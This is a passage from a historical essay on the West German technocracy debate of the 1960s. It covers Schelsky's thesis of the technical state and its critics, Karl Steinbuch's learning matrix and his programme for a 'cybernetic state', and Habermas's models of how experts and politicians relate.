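# Karl Steinbuch and the West German technocracy debate of the 1960s

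## Schelsky's thesis of the technical state and its first critics, 1961–1966

In the West German technocracy debate, which ran from 1961 into the 1970s, sociologists, philosophers and natural scientists argued about whether science and technology were replacing political decision. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky started the debate with a lecture on what he called the technical state, and philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Hermann Lübbe later continued it. Karl Steinbuch came to the same questions through his work on communications technology at the Technische Hochschule in Karlsruhe. He became publicly known as an advocate of cybernetics, the study of control and communication by feedback in machines, organisms and societies. In the 1960s he called for scientific planning and a "cybernetic state". Dieter Suhr's *Ansätze zur kybernetischen Betrachtung von Recht und Staat* opens a survey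 of cybernetic writing on law with Steinbuch's challenge to future lawyers, politicians and managers. Whether this made Steinbuch a technocrat depends on the meaning of the word, which West Germans used in at least two ways.

### Technocracy and planning

Sophie Haring, in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs*, distinguishes the two meanings of technocracy. The older one is rule by experts. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon argued for it early in the nineteenth century. He reasoned that if France lost its rulers overnight, people would grieve but the state would carry on, while if it lost its best scientists, technicians and craftsmen, it would need at least a generation to recover. The American economist Thorstein Veblen proposed a "soviet of technicians" in 1921. Both men still expected people to give the orders and changed only who would give them. In the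 newer meaning, technical requirements, rather than any ruler, determine what the state must do, and whoever holds office carries it out. The German word for such a requirement is *Sachzwang* (factual constraint), which is said to follow from the facts of a technical situation and to leave no political choice.

Frisch (1955) noted in *Nach dem Kapitalismus* that people mostly used "technocrat" to disparage specialists with a very narrow outlook beyond their profession.

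"Planning" had an even worse reputation. Since the 1930s, liberal thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Karl Popper had equated it with utopian ideology and totalitarian control, which the historian Dirk van Laak (2010) explains chiefly as a reaction to Soviet and Nazi attempts to order society. West Germans had lived through the Nazi attempt and had East Germany's planned economy next door. *Planung als Utopie* (2008) reports that planning for the economy or society as a whole was taboo in the Federal Republic around 1960, and that no other country associated it so strongly with one-party dictatorship. The taboo applied to the word and the scale more than to the practice. The federal government had run a Federal Youth Plan since 1950, and nobody took it as a sign of dictatorship.

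The taboo on planning faded quickly. The Cold War eased after the Berlin and Cuban crises, and the Kennedy administration brought elements of planning into American economic policy. In October 1962 the Commission of the European Economic Community proposed long-range economic programming based on forecasts, which led to a fierce quarrel between its president, Walter Hallstein, and the West German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard. Friedemann Hahn's *Von Unsinn bis Untergang* (2006) treats the Commission's memorandum as the trigger for the West German planning debate. Alarm about the schools followed in 1963–64, and by 1965 the jurist Joseph Kaiser was calling planning the great trend of the age. After the recession of 1966–67 most contemporaries credited the recovery to the Social Democratic economics minister Karl Schiller and his *Globalsteuerung*, the steering of the economy as a whole,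 and planning now looked progressive. The Social-Liberal government that took office in 1969 tried to turn the Chancellery into a planning centre for all ministries and federal states. The attempt failed within about a year because its planners had overestimated how much the civil service could process and underestimated how stubbornly ministries and states would defend their own powers.

Schelsky spoke at the very beginning of this curve, when hardly anyone in Bonn would have admitted to planning at all.

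### The argument of 1961

Schelsky was one of the best-known sociologists in West Germany. In *Helmut Schelsky* (2009), Bernhard Schäfers recalls that Ralf Dahrendorf described him as a scholar who was also "a public professor". An essay in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2011) places him beside Hans Freyer, Arnold Gehlen and Ernst Forsthoff as a leading voice of "technocratic conservatism". Schelsky had already taken up the theme in *Berechtigung und Anmassung in der Manager-Herrschaft* (1950), where he examined James Burnham's thesis that managers were taking over from owners. He attributed the thesis's appeal partly to a common belief that bureaucracy had given power to people who used to be mere subordinates.

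On 15 March 1961 Schelsky lectured to a research association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia on "Man in Scientific Civilisation". He discussed the state only as an illustration, but the journal *Atomzeitalter* ("Atomic Age") printed that part separately as "Democratic State and Modern Technology", and the debate centred on it.

Schelsky started from an account of technology that Haring reconstructs in detail. Modern technicians break an object or action down into elements that do not occur separately in nature, then recombine them for the greatest effect. Every problem therefore has, at least in the limit, one scientifically best solution, which Schelsky called, in English, the "best one way". Techniques for managing economies, organisations and individual people follow the same pattern. The process sustains itself, because each technical success creates a social or psychological problem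 that in turn admits only a technical solution. This cycle is the source of factual constraint in Schelsky's sense. Later writers often summarised his view as the rule of a technology that has become autonomous, but Haring points out that he rejected this picture, because he saw technology as human work and thought people submit to constraints they have made themselves.

Schelsky argued that only the state could pay for modern technology and coordinate and control its various possibilities. It had already taken on this role in large-scale industry, education and research. But a state that takes on technical tasks has to follow their technical requirements. Schelsky therefore redefined the sovereign as whoever commands the most effective scientific and technical means in a society. His definition left out the act of deciding, which was central to the jurist Carl Schmitt's 1922 definition of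 the sovereign as he who decides on the exception. In Schelsky's account, the state's tasks keep growing because it claims the greatest effectiveness for itself.

The politician accordingly analyses, constructs, plans and carries out, but no longer decides. In Hahn's account of the next step, he has to call in experts on many questions and is free only to choose between their reports. Even that freedom shrinks as science improves, because at an optimal state of knowledge different specialists will reach the same finding on the same matter. Schelsky believed that he could already observe this tendency towards ever fewer political decisions in a state with ever wider powers.

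Earlier states had to justify their rule, and they appealed to God, the nation or the will of the people. In Schelsky's account, technical means need no such justification. One "rules" with them because they work, and for as long as they work optimally. Forming a political will is reduced to an aid that makes up for the technical state's imperfections, useful mainly for persuading citizens to accept measures that the facts have already determined.

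In Schelsky's account, democracy then loses its substance without anyone abolishing it. Elections, parliament and government remain, but the government administers factual necessities, parliament checks whether they really are necessities, and the people become an object of the state's techniques. The technical state does this, Schelsky wrote, "without being anti-democratic". The old forms of rule may survive as empty shells. He did not call this condition technocracy himself, and Haring's explanation is that nobody rules in Schelsky's technical state. Its experts only operate an apparatus, unlike Veblen's engineers, who command.

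Schelsky called the technical state a "model", and Haring reads it as an ideal type, a deliberately purified construction that sociologists compare with reality. The complete agreement of experts is part of this ideal type, since it holds only where knowledge is perfect. But Schelsky also made predictions. He announced a "new basic relation" between human beings, in which factual laws replace political norms, and he expected ideologies to lose their hold because technical arguments work underneath them. He also predicted that long-range planning would become impossible in a scientific civilisation, because each advance creates problems that no one foresaw, so means come to determine ends and people can only manage from one problem to the next. Haferkamp (1987) later reduced the thesis to statements of trend, including that politicians increasingly orient themselves by science and that technical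 knowledge for governing exists and is in use.

Schelsky expresses his fears most openly when he writes about citizens. He argues that opinion research and propaganda turn opinion into a product that specialists can steer, that constant emotional agitation wears down people's judgement, and that too much information makes them less fit for democracy. He never separated these fears from his forecast, or the forecast from his model, which gave him an unfair advantage. He could answer critics of the forecast by saying it was only a model, and critics of the model by pointing to the ministries in Bonn.

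### Two power stations

An invented case shows how much Schelsky's argument depends on experts agreeing. A government must choose between a nuclear and a coal-fired power station, each to deliver six billion kilowatt-hours a year, and it has two expert reports with opposite recommendations. If the reports differ over building costs or the future price of uranium, his argument holds up well. Better data will narrow the gap, and a minister who follows the worse data is making a mistake rather than exercising a political freedom worth defending.

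Suppose the experts do come to agree that nuclear electricity will cost 3.0 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and coal 3.4, and that the coal station will keep 4,000 miners in work. The nuclear station would then save 24 million marks a year, or 6,000 marks for every job lost. Agreement on these figures does not settle whether the public should pay 6,000 marks a year to keep a miner at work.

Schelsky could have replied that lost jobs are a social problem created by a technical success, and that there are techniques for solving social problems too. If retraining the miners costs less than the nuclear station saves, the station with a retraining scheme is still the better option, and there is again nothing left to decide politically. But this follows only for someone who accepts cost as the measure and thinks that a retrained miner has lost nothing that matters. The experts therefore need to agree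 on a common scale of value as well as on the facts, and progress in reactor physics will not give them one. Schelsky did hold that efficiency was becoming the general standard of human conduct. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people want, which a sociologist would have to check.

Greven (1987), in *„Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, objects on both counts. Engineers generally have several workable solutions even to simple problems, and the supposedly best one often turns out to be the most profitable under existing conditions. Engineers can at least compare machines by their efficiency, but people in conflict over values have no such common measure. He also finds it remarkable that Schelsky, who cared so much about the empirical grounding of sociology, exempted this premise from any test.

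### The replies in *Atomzeitalter*

*Atomzeitalter* became the forum of the dispute, and Hahn gives the main replies. Eugen Kogon, co-editor of the *Frankfurter Hefte* and a survivor of Buchenwald, answered in the same year. He argued that scientific and technical progress does not hollow out the political order, because the "fundamental norms" on which that order rests are inherent in human existence. He described the state as a relation of leadership and execution that orders the conditions of social life by law and power. This is an inadequate answer to Schelsky's forecast, since Schelsky could grant that people have norms and still deny that those norms influence anything. It is a better answer to his remark about legitimacy, because people can ask whether the state orders the conditions of their lives justly, even if the power stations run smoothly.

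Hans Paul Bahrdt, professor of sociology at the Technische Hochschule in Hannover, doubted that Schelsky's model captured the important tendencies of the time. He accepted that machines reduce people to something like robots in some places, but argued that elsewhere they leave people with tasks that no machine can perform, and that a technical world keeps functioning only if people hold back from adapting to it completely. On this view, a world as fully adapted as the one Schelsky described would be about to break down. Bahrdt also argued that an account of humanity's inescapable future soothes the bad conscience of intellectuals who do nothing, by letting them feel that they belong to the few who know and releasing them from any duty to act. He compared the effect to that of Oswald Spengler's *Decline of the West*, which had encouraged a similar "self-satisfied quietism" among the educated.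 The comparison was harsh but probably fair, though only his argument about machines counts against the thesis itself.

Helmut Krauch was a natural scientist who headed a study group in Heidelberg. The group had started in 1958 with radiation chemistry and later moved into information technology and environmental protection. Krauch conceded that many decisions had outgrown ordinary judgement and experience, and he saw a main difficulty in processing data and information. He thought the danger to democracy came from the people involved, because scientists were weak in political thinking and politicians mistook technical progress for a historical process with its own laws. He argued that political forces also drive technology, alongside natural laws, the properties of materials and what engineers have already built, and that this was most visible in armaments, atomic and rocket research.

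Of the replies of 1961, Krauch's did the most damage to Schelsky's thesis. Schelsky had reasoned that the state must pay for technology and therefore falls under its requirements. But whoever pays for research also has a say in which research gets done, and a government that has ordered rockets can hardly present them as a constraint imposed from outside.

Two years later the sociologist Christian von Ferber put people back into the account of technocracy, from which Schelsky had removed them. He defined technocracy as a situation in which the "scientific-technical intelligentsia" claims political leadership and society accepts the claim. Its power rests on knowledge rather than, as with other ruling classes, on ownership of the means of production. The public cannot judge what experts know, so it relies on their status. Experts also encode their knowledge, shielding it from common sense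 and even from one another, and so acquire a monopoly that they can exploit in dealing with politicians, who are laymen. Technical progress strengthens their position further because it removes old limits, such as scarce capital, and makes the expert the "guardian" of all that is now possible.

Ferber's account leads to a different remedy, because citizens can demand access when they face a monopoly but can do nothing about a true factual constraint. He reminded his readers that a political mandate requires no specialist knowledge, and that citizens can hold decision-makers to account as long as the grounds for decisions remain open to inspection. He did not explain how a layman could inspect what experts had encoded, and the problem was still unresolved when the journal's debate ended.

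### Against the planners

By 1966 the planners were on the offensive, and Schelsky attacked them in response to *Models for a New World*, a book series that the writer Robert Jungk and Hans Josef Mundt had edited since 1964. Jungk wanted to awaken the "social imagination" of his contemporaries and present many possible futures, which he thought should interest everyone, not only experts. He also directly contradicted Schelsky's 1961 lecture by writing that facts now compelled people far less than before, because humans had gained such power over the material world.

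Schelsky replied with an essay, "Planning the Future", whose subtitle refers to "the rational utopia and the ideology of rationality". According to Hahn, Schelsky thought that the planners, who claimed to have left ideology behind, had made applied science itself into a utopia and wanted planning to become the leading consciousness of the age. He also objected that they popularised so freely that scientific criticism of their writing was no longer possible. *Planung als Utopie* adds his objection that they treated one utopia, the functional construction of society, as absolute and so pushed out the others, whose rivalry had until then driven social and cultural progress. In warning against a seizure of power by planning technocrats, he was, oddly, in agreement with his left-wing adversary Theodor W. Adorno. The charge had some substance, since Claus Koch and Dieter Senghaas, who collected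 texts of the technocracy debate in 1970, found technocratic traits in much of what the left had written in those years, including Jungk's series.

In a second essay of the same period, *Über die Abstraktheiten des »technischen« Planungsbegriffs in den Sozialwissenschaften*, Schelsky (1967) criticised the idea of planning itself. A builder imagines the finished house and then makes it out of suitable material. Since Saint-Simon, social thinkers had applied this procedure to society, treating existing institutions and living people as material for an order already completed in someone's head. Because people, unlike bricks, have a will of their own, a plan for them works only if they want the same thing. Planners can bring that about by increasing the power to command or by taking the matter out of political conflict. The second way succeeds in small groups and narrow fields. The more of social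 life a plan covers, the more it tends towards the first, and a plan for the whole of society tends to presuppose total rule. He wrote that some planners made total rule their programme and others hid it behind good intentions.

No advocate of rule by planners would have written this. In the essay, Schelsky also uses "factual constraint" in a new sense. In 1961 he had meant a constraint that came from technical civilisation as a whole and that no one in particular had imposed. Now he wrote that in technical planning for society it is the constraint of the plan. In his account, goals that someone has set in advance force the choice of means, and the goals themselves may be quite fantastic. This is close to what Krauch had told him about rockets, though Schelsky did not mention Krauch. He recommended that social scientists study the social conditions of something simple, such as building a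 house, before they took on society as a whole.

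## Steinbuch's programme of scientific planning, 1961–1969

Around 1960 Steinbuch was developing an electrical circuit that could learn to recognise patterns, and several ideas from that work reappeared in his later proposals for the state.

Steinbuch, a baker's son, began to study physics in Stuttgart in 1938. The KIT-Archiv, which holds his papers, records war service in France and Russia and a doctorate during leave from the front in 1944. Late in the war he worked on direction finders for the navy and on a one-man torpedo. From 1948 he spent ten years at the telecommunications company Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL). There he automated ordering and dispatch for the mail-order house Quelle, and while doing so coined *Informatik*, the German word for computer science. He became a professor in Karlsruhe in 1958.

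### A circuit that learned

In a lecture at Karlsruhe in June 1959, Steinbuch described the difficulty that led him to learning machines. Writing programs for numerical tasks had become routine, but nobody knew how to write one for translating a text or finding new mathematical laws (Aumann 2007, *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*). Steinbuch therefore wanted machines that would find the necessary steps themselves. Such a machine would try out various measures in an internal model of the outside world, then carry out only the one that produced the desired reaction in the model. He conceded that the computers of the time had too little memory to model anything complicated, but he expected that to change.

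Steinbuch's first attempt was the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"), which he presented in 1961. It imitated the conditioned reflex, by which Pavlov's dogs came to connect a signal with food. The circuit is a grid in which one set of wires stands for the properties of an object and the other for its possible meanings. In the learning phase, an operator presents properties and meaning together, and the connections change where the active wires cross. Afterwards, presenting either one calls up the other. *Lernmatrix*, a catalogue entry from the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe, describes a surviving example from 1969 that uses two hundred relays for learning and reads five vowels, in capitals and small letters, through photocells.

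Steinbuch later coupled several of these grids into a device that adapted its behaviour to its surroundings according to a scale of values, which its designer had to supply. When he wrote about politics, he kept this separation between setting values and working out how to act on them.

The Lernmatrix failed as a product. Steinbuch had recommended it to SEL in 1960 as "a magic wand for learning processes", but admitted in the same letter that he could hardly name an urgent use for it. SEL withdrew in November 1961 and no other company took its place. By about 1970 his own institute had stopped trying to build the circuit and simulated learning on ordinary digital computers. Steinbuch himself had largely left research by then. Seefried (2015), in *Zukünfte*, writes that he lost touch with it in the mid-1960s and never moved from analogue to digital technology. He therefore made his largest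 claims about what computers would do for society when he no longer worked on them himself.

### From the brain to the future

*Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Man", 1961) made Steinbuch famous. Cybernetics compares things by what they do, so he could treat brains and machines alike even though they are made of different materials. He argued that science can analyse human thinking as rationally as it analyses metabolism, and that the arrangement and interaction of the organism's parts would fully explain how a person takes in, processes, stores and gives out information. If that is right, a society's bad thinking has causes that people can find and remove, and Steinbuch tried to find them.

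Steinbuch already suspected that German intellectuals were to blame. In an article of the same year, which Hahn quotes, he found it depressing how readily the typical German intellectual admitted, almost with pride, to knowing nothing about science and technology. The Viennese computer scientist Heinz Zemanek later thought that the praise and attacks *Automat und Mensch* received had given Steinbuch a sense of mission. He gave lectures, appeared on radio and television, and wrote increasingly for general readers.

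*Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966) covered the history and future of communications technology. In these years Steinbuch forecast "information banks" that governments, authorities and ordinary citizens could consult by telephone. He also forecast teaching machines that would divide a subject into small steps, test pupils by multiple choice and partly replace the teacher in elementary schools. The pace of change worried him. He argued that inventions were following one another ever faster because more people were working on new technology and computers made their work more efficient. He compared technical progress to a vehicle gathering speed with nobody in control of it, and concluded that society had to plan. Seefried points out that this alarm was useful to him, since he offered cybernetics as the remedy. That is a good reason to be cautious about his tone, but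 it does not show that he was wrong about the speed of change.

Planning on this scale required forecasts, and from 1966 Steinbuch supported futurology, a new field that tried to forecast and shape the future scientifically. Here he disagreed with Schelsky, who had expected long-range planning to become impossible. Steinbuch replied in effect that technology would cause the greatest changes and was the easiest to forecast, because innovations take years to develop and need a great deal of money. This argument works for a reactor already under construction but less well for how people will use the electricity, which is the kind of social consequence Schelsky had in mind. Steinbuch's own record was mixed even on technical forecasts. In 1959 he correctly expected learning systems to become important in many fields over the coming decades, but he also told SEL that the Lernmatrix would open up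 whole new areas of communications engineering.

### The argument of *Falsch programmiert*

By 1968 Steinbuch had expanded his complaint about intellectuals into a theory of what was wrong with Germany. *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed") discussed the "technological gap", the lag behind the United States that he saw above all in aerospace and computing. Hahn quotes a passage in which Steinbuch called this failure an intellectual problem and only secondarily one of finance or organisation. He argued that young engineers worked under poor conditions because the country was dominated by an ideology that did not really favour scientific progress. Heyder's 1968 review, *Auf falschem Kurs in die Zukunft?*, quotes the sentence behind the book's title: "The German problem is wrongly programmed intelligence." Steinbuch thought Germans were diligent, brave and clever enough, but that their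 philosophy was wretched.

He called this philosophy the *Hinterwelt*, the "world behind", and contrasted it with the *Vorderwelt*, the world in front of us, where people have to live. It had grown out of Romanticism and political reaction and had long served monarchy and church. Steinbuch argued that it led people to waste their strength and hopes on something beyond reality. He also argued that it kept society from thinking seriously about its future, which left the country exposed to accidental and possibly criminal developments. In his view, no rival way of thinking could establish itself because adherents of the *Hinterwelt* controlled education, publishing and appointments.

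Steinbuch's gravest accusation concerned National Socialism. He recalled harmless family men who had signed deportation orders as correctly and indifferently as they had once filled in delivery notes for children's milk. He attributed their indifference to the belief that mind and body belong to two different worlds, which he argued also leads people to separate thinking from acting and morality from conduct. He blamed German professors for teaching ways of thinking that led directly to Nazism, and complained that the same minds were still at work in the Federal Republic.

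This explanation is weak, though it has some basis, since many German professors did welcome the regime. Philosophers in France and England had also separated mind and body, so the separation cannot by itself account for what Germans did. An official who processes a deportation order faultlessly and never asks what it is for also looks more like a technician than a Romantic. Steinbuch did include himself when he wrote that "we all" had failed to dispute the legitimacy of the Nazi authorities, but he may have been less passive than this suggests. In a statement on removing his name from its computer centre, KIT (2023), the successor of his university, cited research by the historian Anton Guhl according to which the young Steinbuch had identified with unacceptable acts of war.

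Steinbuch wanted reform to begin in the schools. He thought that discussing alternatives was a waste of time as long as the Hinterwelt held its monopoly there. He wanted an education based on logic, semantics (the study of meaning) and cybernetics. His reason closely resembles his 1959 argument for building learning machines, which he wanted for tasks that no programmer could set out beforehand. In 1968 he wrote that people would have less and less use for behaviour programmed in advance and would need to act sensibly in situations nobody could have thought through. He concluded that schools should provide models of thought that help people understand unfamiliar surroundings.

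Steinbuch did not want to rationalise everything. He wrote that reason is no help in consoling another person and no substitute for religious faith. The churches annoyed him because they always did the right thing too late, but he saw strong forces in them that were ready to face the future, and he worried about what would become of a society that gave up Christianity altogether.

### Computers and decisions

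Steinbuch suspected that the computer was changing people's thinking more than space travel or nuclear technology was. Because it calculates fast, stores a great deal and makes better methods practical, people could rationally study many problems they had traditionally regarded as "irrational". He compared the computer to a catalyst of enlightenment. On this view, a ministry that could previously only guess how closing a pit would affect a town might work through several versions of the closure before choosing one.

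A common objection was that machines are not intelligent because they do only what their makers have put into them. Steinbuch answered that the same holds for people. He found the difference between programming a machine for highly skilled work and training an apprentice "very superficial", and argued that if intelligence had to arise without communication with the outside world, humans could not be called intelligent either. This is a good answer to the claim about where ability comes from, but it leaves out a difference that matters more in politics. A trained apprentice can refuse a job and has to answer for his work, and nobody had built a machine that could refuse a job or be held responsible for its work.

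Steinbuch's writings on machines make it fairly clear that he would have let them look for means but left the ends to people. The learning machine of 1959 selects its own course of action, but only to achieve an effect that someone else desires. The coupled grids adapt to a scale of values that they receive from outside. In his writings on the future, the computer simulates events and calculates, as often as necessary, what would follow from a given decision. *Falsch programmiert* adds that any study of how decisions come about shows the great importance of the value system. In none of these cases does a computer choose political goals.

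One of Steinbuch's remarks weakens this division. According to Seefried, he expected that the final test of "rational" thinking would be whether a computer could reproduce it, and he recommended this kind of rationality for future value systems as well. A value that no computer could process would then count as irrational. Computers would still not set goals, but they would influence which goals people could propose without embarrassment.

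### Experts and citizens

In an essay that Robert Jungk published in 1969, Steinbuch wrote that plans for the future were now "the work of research groups and computers" rather than of solitary philosophers of the state and prophets. He accordingly defined futurology narrowly, as collecting facts, letting experts criticise one another and using large computers to connect the results. He gave the computers the decisive role. He excluded surveys of what people outside the relevant fields expected from the core of futurology because he thought they led too far from scientific knowledge.

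Steinbuch gave experts a say in values too. He wrote in *Falsch programmiert* that any future value system had to meet three requirements: its instructions must serve human life, its assertions must correspond to reality, and people must be able to put it into practice in the course of history. He recognised that hardly anyone would object to such abstract demands and that difficulties would arise over the details. There, he argued, the advice of experienced anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists should carry more weight than "old parchments".

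The three requirements would not settle the choice between the two power stations. Keeping a miner at work serves human life, and so does spending the same money on hospitals. Both policies are compatible with the facts, and a government could carry out either. Psychologists and sociologists can usefully report what unemployment does to miners and their town, but their findings cannot settle whether the money should go to the miners or the hospitals.

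Steinbuch did not claim that it could. In the passage, he ranks experts above tradition and does not mention voters. He was wary of popular opinion, however, and wanted future values to differ clearly from the narrowness and intolerance of "healthy popular feeling", a phrase that Nazi criminal law had made notorious.

Yet in the same book Steinbuch wrote that decisions about where society is going cannot be the privilege of a few, because "where all have to suffer under the wrong decisions", all have a right to take part in making them. This argument is sound, and it does not depend on how much citizens know, since people who cannot judge a reactor's design still have to live near it. Steinbuch also urged West Germans to demand more from politicians in return for their consent, and to expect them to have intellectual and moral ability as well as a clear idea of where they were heading.

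Steinbuch applied the principle to the economy. Once technology was fully developed, he argued, society would have to control raw materials, energy sources and the means of communication, because he saw no other way to ensure that they would ultimately be used to meet human needs rather than to serve individual egoism. He saw little to recommend private management, since the taxpayer had to step in whenever it ended in catastrophe. He wanted a gradual transition without revolution. He called himself a socialist on these grounds and insisted that his socialism was based on insight and had nothing to do with metaphysics.

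Seefried doubts that Steinbuch's democratic language reflected deep conviction, and the timing supports her. The language appears mainly in 1968 and 1969, when he was drawing closer to the Social Democrats and spoke at a party conference in Bavaria. He had earlier held that futurology should observe developments from a distance and proclaim no goals. Now he wanted it to study desirable futures as well, and called for "concrete, criticisable" social utopias that people could play through in public. But the Social Democrats had given up general nationalisation as a programme in 1959, so if Steinbuch had only wanted to please their leaders, he would hardly have chosen the public control of energy and raw materials as his theme.

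### The cybernetic state

Steinbuch combined these ideas in the model of a cybernetic state. He presented it in *Falsch programmiert* and, in much the same terms, in a lecture on technology and society in the year 2000 at a 1968 conference of the Sozialakademie Dortmund. Scholz (1969) published the lecture in *Die Rolle der Wissenschaft in der modernen Gesellschaft*, along with one by Hermann Lübbe on technocracy. The state's functions would be rationalised "to the highest perfection" but would serve only purposes that people had consciously chosen. In the Dortmund version, which Hahn quotes, Steinbuch said that people must not let "alleged factual constraints" distract them. The human being must remain the *kybernetes*, the Greek word for steersman that gave cybernetics its name, and must supply the standards and set the goals.

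An engineer would have had in mind something like a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set and turns the heating up or down. A better thermostat does this more accurately, but it cannot determine whether the occupants should prefer 18 degrees or 22. Similarly, making a state's administration more efficient does not determine what goals it should serve.

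Steinbuch and Schelsky both expected the state to rely increasingly on scientific methods, but they disagreed on a decisive point. Schelsky thought a perfect technical state would have nothing left to decide, whereas in Steinbuch's model even perfect technique does not settle which ends to pursue. When Steinbuch spoke of "alleged" constraints, he was denying that technical facts can determine a goal.

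Steinbuch was right as a matter of logic, but his model is a much weaker answer to Schelsky's forecast, because Schelsky described what he thought was happening and Steinbuch described what ought to happen. Even if the goals have to come from people, people may fail to set them. A government with a large nuclear industry may go on building reactors because it has the engineers, the factories and the debts, whatever its citizens want. Steinbuch's reference to consciously chosen purposes suggests that he saw this danger, but he warned against it without proposing a mechanism to prevent it.

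Steinbuch was inconsistent in rejecting factual constraints. He argued that society would "have to" introduce public control of energy and raw materials, and that people should begin working towards it because it was unavoidable in the long run. Schelsky could have argued the same way. Steinbuch would presumably have replied that the necessity depended on the goal of putting human needs first, and that anyone who rejected this goal was free of the constraint. But if people could escape the constraint by rejecting the goal, he should not have called the development "unavoidable".

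The larger gap concerns the steersman. Steinbuch wrote of "the human being" in the singular, although a country contains millions of people who want different things. He said that all had a right to take part, that people should discuss possible futures publicly and that society should control key industries. As far as the detailed accounts by Heyder, Hahn and Seefried show, he did not say how disagreements about the goals would be settled. None of them reports a proposal for new powers of parliament, referendums or citizens' assemblies to turn people's differing wishes into a goal for the planners. The information banks came closest to a practical provision for citizens, since anyone with a telephone could have looked up some of what the experts knew. That would have partly answered Ferber's worry about encoded knowledge, but citizens would still have had no means of telling the cybernetic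 state what to do.

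## Habermas and Lübbe on science and political power, 1964–1968

Several years before *Falsch programmiert*, Jürgen Habermas asked how citizens could take part in decisions that depend on expert knowledge. He belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a circle of social theorists who drew on Hegel and Marx. In his 1964 essay *Verwissenschaftlichte Politik und öffentliche Meinung* ("Scientised Politics and Public Opinion"), he distinguished three models of how experts and politicians work together.

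### Three models of expertise and politics

The decisionistic model, which goes back to Max Weber, strictly divides the work between experts and politicians. Experts find out which means would achieve an end and at what cost, and politicians choose the end. According to the blog philosophytweet (2019), decisionism assumes that there is no public interest, only a clash of subjective values on which people cannot reach rational agreement even in principle. On this view, an expert can tell a minister how to build 10,000 flats, but nobody can prove by argument that flats matter more than roads, so the minister simply decides.

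Habermas objected that people's ends depend on what they know about means. Nobody could want nuclear electricity before physicists had split the atom, and some people who want it will change their minds when they learn what it costs. If facts can change people's ends in this way, ends are open to argument. He also objected to the role the model leaves to citizens. If nobody can give reasons for ends, voters have nothing to discuss and can only approve the people who will decide for them.

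In the technocratic model, the experts' findings determine policy and politicians carry it out. Schelsky's technical state is the extreme case. Habermas replied that technical progress seems to follow its own laws only as long as nobody examines the social interests that direct it. He also denied that a technical answer can settle a practical question, his term for a question about how people should live together. A traffic engineer can show that a motorway through a park would save each commuter ten minutes a day, but the town still has to decide whether to give up the park.

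Habermas's own proposal, the pragmatistic model, takes its name from American pragmatism, especially that of John Dewey. In this model, experts and politicians advise each other continuously. Politicians tell researchers what people need, and the researchers' results change what people think they need. Habermas insisted on including the public, because ministers and their advisers could otherwise revise society's values among themselves.

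The political scientist Fritz Sager (2007) used the models in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, a survey of the Swiss cantons' efforts to prevent alcohol abuse. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policies, while those where scientists or politicians had great influence delivered more services. Cantons whose dominant administrators had close ties to science did best overall. This result hardly favours Habermas's model, but it concerns the quality and delivery of policies. His case for public discussion concerns who has a right to choose them, and a canton can prevent alcohol abuse efficiently without consulting the public.

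### Work and interaction

Four years later, Habermas returned to the technocratic model and now asked why so many people believed in it. *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* (Habermas 1968) starts from Weber's concept of rationalisation, the process by which more and more areas of life come under standards of rational decision. Planning takes this process a step further. Habermas called planning purposive-rational action "of the second order", because planners set up and improve systems in which other people then act efficiently.

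Herbert Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School, had objected that Weber's rationality was not neutral. He suspected that the concept of technical reason was itself an ideology, and that engineers built domination over nature and people into the technical apparatus from the start. Habermas accepted part of this. Critics had once condemned a society if people went without things its factories could easily have supplied. Now governments pointed to that same productive capacity to justify the existing order. Habermas wrote that, on these terms, a critic can say at most that society is "wrongly programmed".

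Habermas put those two words in quotation marks, and they are the title of Steinbuch's book of the same year. He does not name Steinbuch anywhere in the essay, so an allusion is only a reasonable guess. If he did mean Steinbuch, the remark was dismissive, since it implies that such criticism accepts the system's own standard and offers only to repair the system.

Habermas agreed with Marcuse only up to this point. If domination lies in science itself, liberation requires a different science and technology, and Habermas could not see what these would be. He relied here on the conservative anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who had described how human beings transferred their own functions to technical devices, first the work of hands and legs, then the body's production of energy, then the functions of the eyes, ears and skin, and finally the controlling functions of the brain. Habermas concluded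 that technology follows the structure of human work, and that people who have to work to live cannot exchange it for a gentler kind. Steinbuch, whose Lernmatrix was a small contribution to the last stage, could have agreed with this argument.

Habermas thought that Weber and Marcuse had both missed the difference between two kinds of action. Purposive-rational action, which he also called work, pursues defined goals under given conditions. It follows technical rules, which rest on knowledge of causes, or strategies, which people derive from their preferences. The second kind, interaction, follows norms, and a norm holds only because at least two people understand and recognise it. Breaking a rule has different consequences in each case. If an engineer miscalculates the load on a bridge, it may collapse, whatever anyone thinks of him. If he takes a bribe from the contractor, the bridge may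 still be sound, and he will suffer only if other people punish him.

"Rationalisation" accordingly has two meanings. In work it means greater technical control, while in interaction it means that people can discuss their norms more freely and live under less repressive and less rigid ones. Habermas argued that greater technical control does not by itself produce any of this freedom, and his case against technocracy depends on that premise.

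The distinction is clear enough for bridges and bribes but harder to apply to a factory. A foreman who speeds up the assembly line is applying a technical rule and also exercising power over people. Habermas claimed only that one kind of action predominates in the economy and the state apparatus. In *The Critique of Power*, Honneth later found two competing accounts of social change in Habermas's writings. One grew out of the criticism of the technocracy thesis and stresses that work and interaction are independent of each other. In the other, which seems closer to the assembly line case, groups fight over how to interpret norms and over the unequal distribution of power.

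### Why the state needs a depoliticised public

Habermas then explained how the technocratic belief had become useful to governments. The legitimacy of liberal capitalism had rested on the fairness of exchange, in which everyone, including the worker who sold his labour, supposedly received equal value. Marx attacked this justification in theory, and it later collapsed in practice, when states had to intervene to keep the economy stable. A government that managed the economy could no longer blame the market for the results. It needed a new justification, and it could not go back to religion or tradition, which had lost their force.

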